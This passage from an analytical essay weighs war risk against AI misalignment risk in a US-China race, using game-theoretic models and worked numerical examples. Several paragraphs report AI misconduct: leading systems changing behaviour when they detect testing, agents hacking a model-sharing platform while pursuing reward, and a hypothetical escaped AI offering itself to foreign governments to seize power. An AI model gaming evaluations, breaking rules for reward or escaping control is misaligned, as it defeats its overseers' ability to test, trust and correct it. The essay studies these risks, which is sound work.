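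Rules also don't settle who may decide that a state has broken them. In 2003 the United States and Britain said they were enforcing Security Council resolutions that Iraq had violated. France, Germany and Russia wanted inspections to continue, and the invasion went ahead without the Council's explicit approval.

Clear rules might even make a strike more tempting. If a state that had accepted the rules was less likely to answer an attack with nuclear weapons, a shorter delay to its AI program would be enough to justify attacking it. The threat of attack would then be more believable and violations presumably rarer, but each violation would be more likely to lead to an attack. The agreement would reduce the risk of war only if it prevented enough violations to offset this.

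Milder penalties would avoid most of this danger, but they work best on states that need foreign chips, and China is making more of its own. Before relying on the threat of force, governments would want to see a powerful member accept the agreed penalty for a small violation and return to the rules.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have so far agreed to much less. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that they discussed AI during trade consultations in September. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The name reflects the Trump administration's habit of using "superintelligence" for AI in general.

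The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. In September, Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

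Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and talked about AI. It is unclear whether officials also held a formal session of the dialogue. Bessent says in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) that the leaders agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Xinhua, China's state news agency, described Xi's position more generally, as keeping AI under human control. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people should control the use of nuclear weapons.

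None of this limits how powerful either country's AI can become, so it does little to solve the commitment problem or reduce the shift in power. The warning channel could still prevent an accidental war, for example if one country's AI escaped control and attacked the other's networks. Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, withholding one of the benefits that might make peace more attractive to Chinese leaders.

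The clearest sign that the channel works would be a government using it to report an embarrassing accident that the other side hadn't noticed. The channel would also have to stay open when relations are bad. In August 2022 China suspended several military contacts with the United States after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and the two countries did not agree to restore them until November 2023.

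## Whether war risk replaces misalignment risk or adds to it

A working channel between Washington and Beijing would help prevent both war and runaway AI. Slowing the approach to powerful AI is harder to judge, because it gives people more time to fix misaligned systems but also gives a rival more time to attack. If nothing else changed, a gradual takeoff would replace some misalignment risk with war risk. But fear of war can make AI less safe, and fear of unsafe AI can make war more likely, so war risk may add to misalignment risk instead of replacing it.

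### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fast path to decisive AI carries a 10 per cent chance of a misalignment catastrophe and a 1 per cent chance of great-power war, while a slow path carries a 4 per cent chance of the catastrophe and a 5 per cent chance of war. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.90 × 0.99, or 10.9 per cent, on the fast path. On the slow path it is 1 − 0.96 × 0.95, or 8.8 per cent, so the slow path is safer even though war is five times as likely.

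Now suppose fear of attack starts a race on the slow path, and the race raises the risk of misalignment.

| Path | Misalignment catastrophe | War | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10% | 1% | 10.9% |
| Slow | 4% | 5% | 8.8% |
| Slow, with racing | 7% | 5% | 11.7% |
| Slow, with no gain in safety | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |

War risk adds to misalignment risk without replacing any of it only in the last row, but the slow path loses its advantage once its misalignment risk passes 6.2 per cent. That happens when fear of attack cancels a little over a third of the safety gain.

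The actual numbers could be very different. Burdette and Demelash judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and nobody has a good way to measure the risk of misalignment. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50 per cent chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though such an AI might be weak enough for people to stop.

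### Haste and secrecy

A project that expects sabotage has reason to hide its work and to finish before the sabotage comes. Miles Brundage warns in the Perry World House collection that the speed of the race already leads developers to cut corners. Fear of an attack would add to that pressure. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to take time and money away from alignment research and to make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. They also think secrecy would make it harder for the public to debate the risks. A secret project would presumably let in fewer outside testers too.

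*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher Tan (2025), assumes that the chance of a misaligned AI is e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how quickly researchers learn. Each extra month therefore removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. This formula gives a sense of how much lost time might matter. If four years of research bring the risk down to 4 per cent, stopping about eight months early leaves it at 7 per cent. Stopping just under seven months early would cancel the slow path's advantage in the example.

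The formula assumes that time always helps and that the risk eventually falls almost to zero. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the leading AI systems can often tell when people are testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, so years of reassuring tests might teach researchers less than they think. However, a gradual approach also reveals problems while systems are still weak. For example, in 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

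### The Manhattan Trap

Americans who want to race to superintelligence usually assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that rival governments know this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and concludes that they also make racing extremely dangerous.

If China's government knows that an American project could destroy its nuclear deterrent, it has reason to attack before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might keep its progress secret, but they think this is unlikely for such a large project. Or China might think it had a good enough chance of winning the race itself. That would require a very close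 race, which would leave the leader no spare time for safety. The condition that removes China's motive to attack would therefore raise the risk of misalignment.

The United States would lose its lead if Chinese spies stole its research, but security tight enough to stop them would give China more reason to attack. It would probably also concentrate the project in fewer places, making it easier to destroy in a single strike.

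Katzke and Futerman also argue that a state could lose control of its AI, because an AI that could defeat any army could defeat that state's army too. They think an AI is likely to give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities rise extremely fast, which is also when people have least time to develop new ways of controlling it.

They think a gradual lead is less likely to become decisive, partly because knowledge would spread to other countries and partly because the losing states would see the result coming and intervene. The second reason is not very reassuring, since the intervention could be a war. On their account, then, a gradual approach carries less risk of misalignment and more risk of war, like the slow path in the example. If progress is gradual at first and abrupt at the end, as in Bostrom's example of the crossover, a state could have reason to fear attack for years and then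 also have little time to control the AI.

Katzke and Futerman also consider what happens if the United States wins the race and keeps control of its AI. The few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, which would make a coup much easier. The example above leaves out this risk. Suppose the chance of a coup is 5 per cent on the fast path, where one project finishes far ahead of the others, and 1 per cent on the slow one. The chance of at least one disaster is then 15.4 per cent on the fast path and 12.5 per cent on the slow path with racing, so the slow path is safer again.

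Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma because racing is so dangerous that each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better to race no matter what the other did. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table seems to swap the 2 and the 0, which would contradict their text.) On these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

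The result depends on how bad it is for a state to be the only one that holds back. If that outcome is worth −10 instead of 0, a state needs to be about 58 per cent sure that its rival will also hold back. A state that thought it could easily control superintelligence might value winning the race alone at more than 10, the value of both states holding back, and would then race even against a rival it trusted completely. Katzke and Futerman's hopeful conclusion therefore depends on governments believing that AI is dangerous to its owner.

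### Whether shared ruin restrains anyone

Tan is much more pessimistic, arguing that even governments that fully understand the danger will race, because an AI catastrophe would ruin everyone, including those who had waited.

Suppose a state has a 90 per cent chance of deploying AGI safely, being first is worth 50, and the project costs 1 to finish. Each state would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. (This scale differs from that of the war examples.) Deploying is then worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 − 1, or −56. But if the state waits and its rival deploys with the same chance of success, the state gets no prize and still faces a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, so it expects to lose 100. It therefore deploys, even though it expects to be worse off than if neither state had.

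The cost of the catastrophe appears on both sides of this comparison and cancels out. In the example, a state will deploy for any prize above about 1.1, but deploying is worth its risks only if the prize is above about 112. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If the catastrophe cost 10,000, the upper limit would rise to about 1,112 and the lower limit would stay the same, so a worse disaster only widens the region. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that doesn't launch a first strike can expect to survive.

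The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a popular version of the argument that compares AGI to a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding. Nobody would build such a product in an ordinary market, but a government might if it thought its rival was about to build one.

The loss from a catastrophe cancels out only if the rival is certain to deploy. If the rival would deploy with probability q, the state's expected loss from waiting is 100q in the example, and waiting is better as long as q is below 56 per cent. If the loss from a catastrophe is 10,000, waiting is better as long as q is below about 96 per cent. A larger potential disaster therefore gives a state more reason to wait, unless it is nearly sure that its rival will deploy anyway.

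Tan is open about this assumption. He contrasts his work with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two states decide whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the harm from misalignment is greater than the gain from being first. Tan thinks it describes the time before a race begins, and that once a race is under way each side assumes the other will accelerate. The choice between the two models therefore depends largely on whether the United States and China are already racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, which favours the RAND model for now, but they warn that China may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold.

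Root's models, also from RAND, include sabotage. In the simplest, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, regardless of what its rival does. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated encounters and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition less stable. The effect of repetition is surprising, since it helps players cooperate in many games. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds the cumulative risks mentioned earlier, such as misalignment. Fear of a common disaster may therefore restrain states whose fear of each other would otherwise prevent cooperation, provided they still believe restraint is possible.

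Tan's model also shows how visibility could make AI less safe even if no one attacks. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival is years behind, the leader can slow down and work on safety. But late in the race, the lagging state may see that the leader is about to succeed and launch its own unfinished AI in self-defence. A state deterred by nuclear weapons from bombing a data centre could still do this, so deterrence might replace some of the war risk with misalignment risk.

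Tan suggests sharing the prize to make losing the race less frightening. In the example, the loser would need 49.8 per cent of it to bring the states' decisions into line with what is best for both together. He also suggests requiring developers to put up money that they would lose if they deployed an AI without a safety certificate. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) objects that these remedies need an authority that can coerce states, and proposes a voluntary fund instead. A promise to share the prize would also face the commitment problem.

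### Fear of the other side's mistakes

A state that thinks its rival is careless has a further reason to go first. If it expects to succeed 90 per cent of the time and its rival only 80 per cent, letting the rival deploy raises the chance of losing 1,000 by 10 percentage points. Tan calls this extra expected loss of 100 the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so the people most worried about a catastrophe may race the hardest. Tan sees this reasoning in the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each justified competing partly by saying that a rival would handle AI worse.

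A government could use the same reasoning to justify an attack, since permanently stopping the rival would remove the whole 20 per cent chance of ruin.

A state could also reduce the danger by helping its rival. Sharing safety methods that raised the rival's chance of success from 80 to 90 per cent would halve the state's own risk from the rival's project without a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use nuclear weapons without authorisation. They argue that no state gains if a rival loses control of its AI, so a state that finds a way to align AI has reason to share it and others have reason to adopt it.

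However, safer methods would also make the rival more likely to end up with a powerful AI that obeys it. Sharing them makes sense only if a state thinks domination by the rival would be less bad than an AI catastrophe. Most people would probably find this an easy judgement, but a government that expects to be overthrown may see little difference between the two.

A failure of AI could also cause a war directly. Rendall and colleagues worry that military automation will leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and that weaker states that are losing ground might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions, and adversaries can manipulate today's AI systems. They also quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an escaped AI might send copies of itself to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate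 the world. If AI failures can cause wars, the two risks are not independent. If every misalignment catastrophe on the slow path also involved a war, the chance of at least one disaster there would be 5 per cent instead of 8.8, but there would be a 4 per cent chance of both, which would presumably be the worst outcome.

### Whether sabotage buys time for safety

Sabotage could reduce the risk of misalignment if it slowed AI while safety research continued. In Tan's formula, adding six months to the four years would lower the risk of misalignment from 4 per cent to about 2.7. The sabotage would be worthwhile only if it raised the risk of war from 5 per cent to no more than about 6.3.

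An attack on a data centre might not give safety researchers those six months, because they need chips to test models and would be delayed too. A leader trying to recover lost time might skip tests. Secretly corrupting a training run could also produce a model that its developers understood less well than they thought.

A threat might work better than an attack if it persuaded the leader to choose a slower method, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope, but it could also push the leader to hurry or hide its work. Barnett and Scher's view that mutual sabotage would carry a lower risk of losing control than an American national project seems most plausible for sabotage early in a gradual takeoff. In the final months of the takeoff, a leader that thought its rival was close behind would be less likely to use a delay for safety work.

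### Whether the two disasters are equally bad

The example gives equal weight to a war and a misalignment catastrophe, but even a nuclear war might leave survivors who could rebuild, while an AI that had taken control might never give it up. Wars could also vary in severity, from a few missiles fired at data centres to the destruction of most large cities. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race: losing it, starting a war and losing control of AI. They say the last could be "far worse" than the others.

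Suppose a war is some fraction as bad as a misalignment catastrophe, and ignore the small chance of both. The slow path with racing, which carries a 7 per cent risk of a misalignment catastrophe and a 5 per cent risk of war, is then better than the fast path whenever that fraction is below three-quarters. If a war is a tenth as bad, the expected loss is 7.5 per cent of a misalignment catastrophe on the slow path and 10.1 per cent on the fast one, which undoes the reversal in the table.

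A war would not permanently remove the risk from AI, because the survivors might still know how to build it and would trust each other even less. If they eventually built it with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, the total chance of losing control would be about 7.7 per cent on the slow path with racing and 10.1 per cent on the fast path. Anyone who cares mainly about permanent disasters should therefore still prefer the slow path, unless racing raised the slow path's misalignment risk to about 9.6 per cent. Anyone who thinks a nuclear war could also end civilisation for good should give the risk of war much more weight.

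Governments may weigh these outcomes differently from the people they govern. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the American government thinks Chinese dominance is as bad as human extinction, it should build superintelligence. But if China also had a 10 per cent chance of losing control, the risk of human extinction would be 2 per cent if the United States held back and at least 10 per cent if it went ahead.

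During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton had to consider whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He thought accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the opposite view from the Cold War, "Better dead than Red", and expect some officials to reason that way about AI. In Katzke and Futerman's example, good evidence that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10 per cent would be enough for the American government to hold back, even if it didn't share Compton's values.
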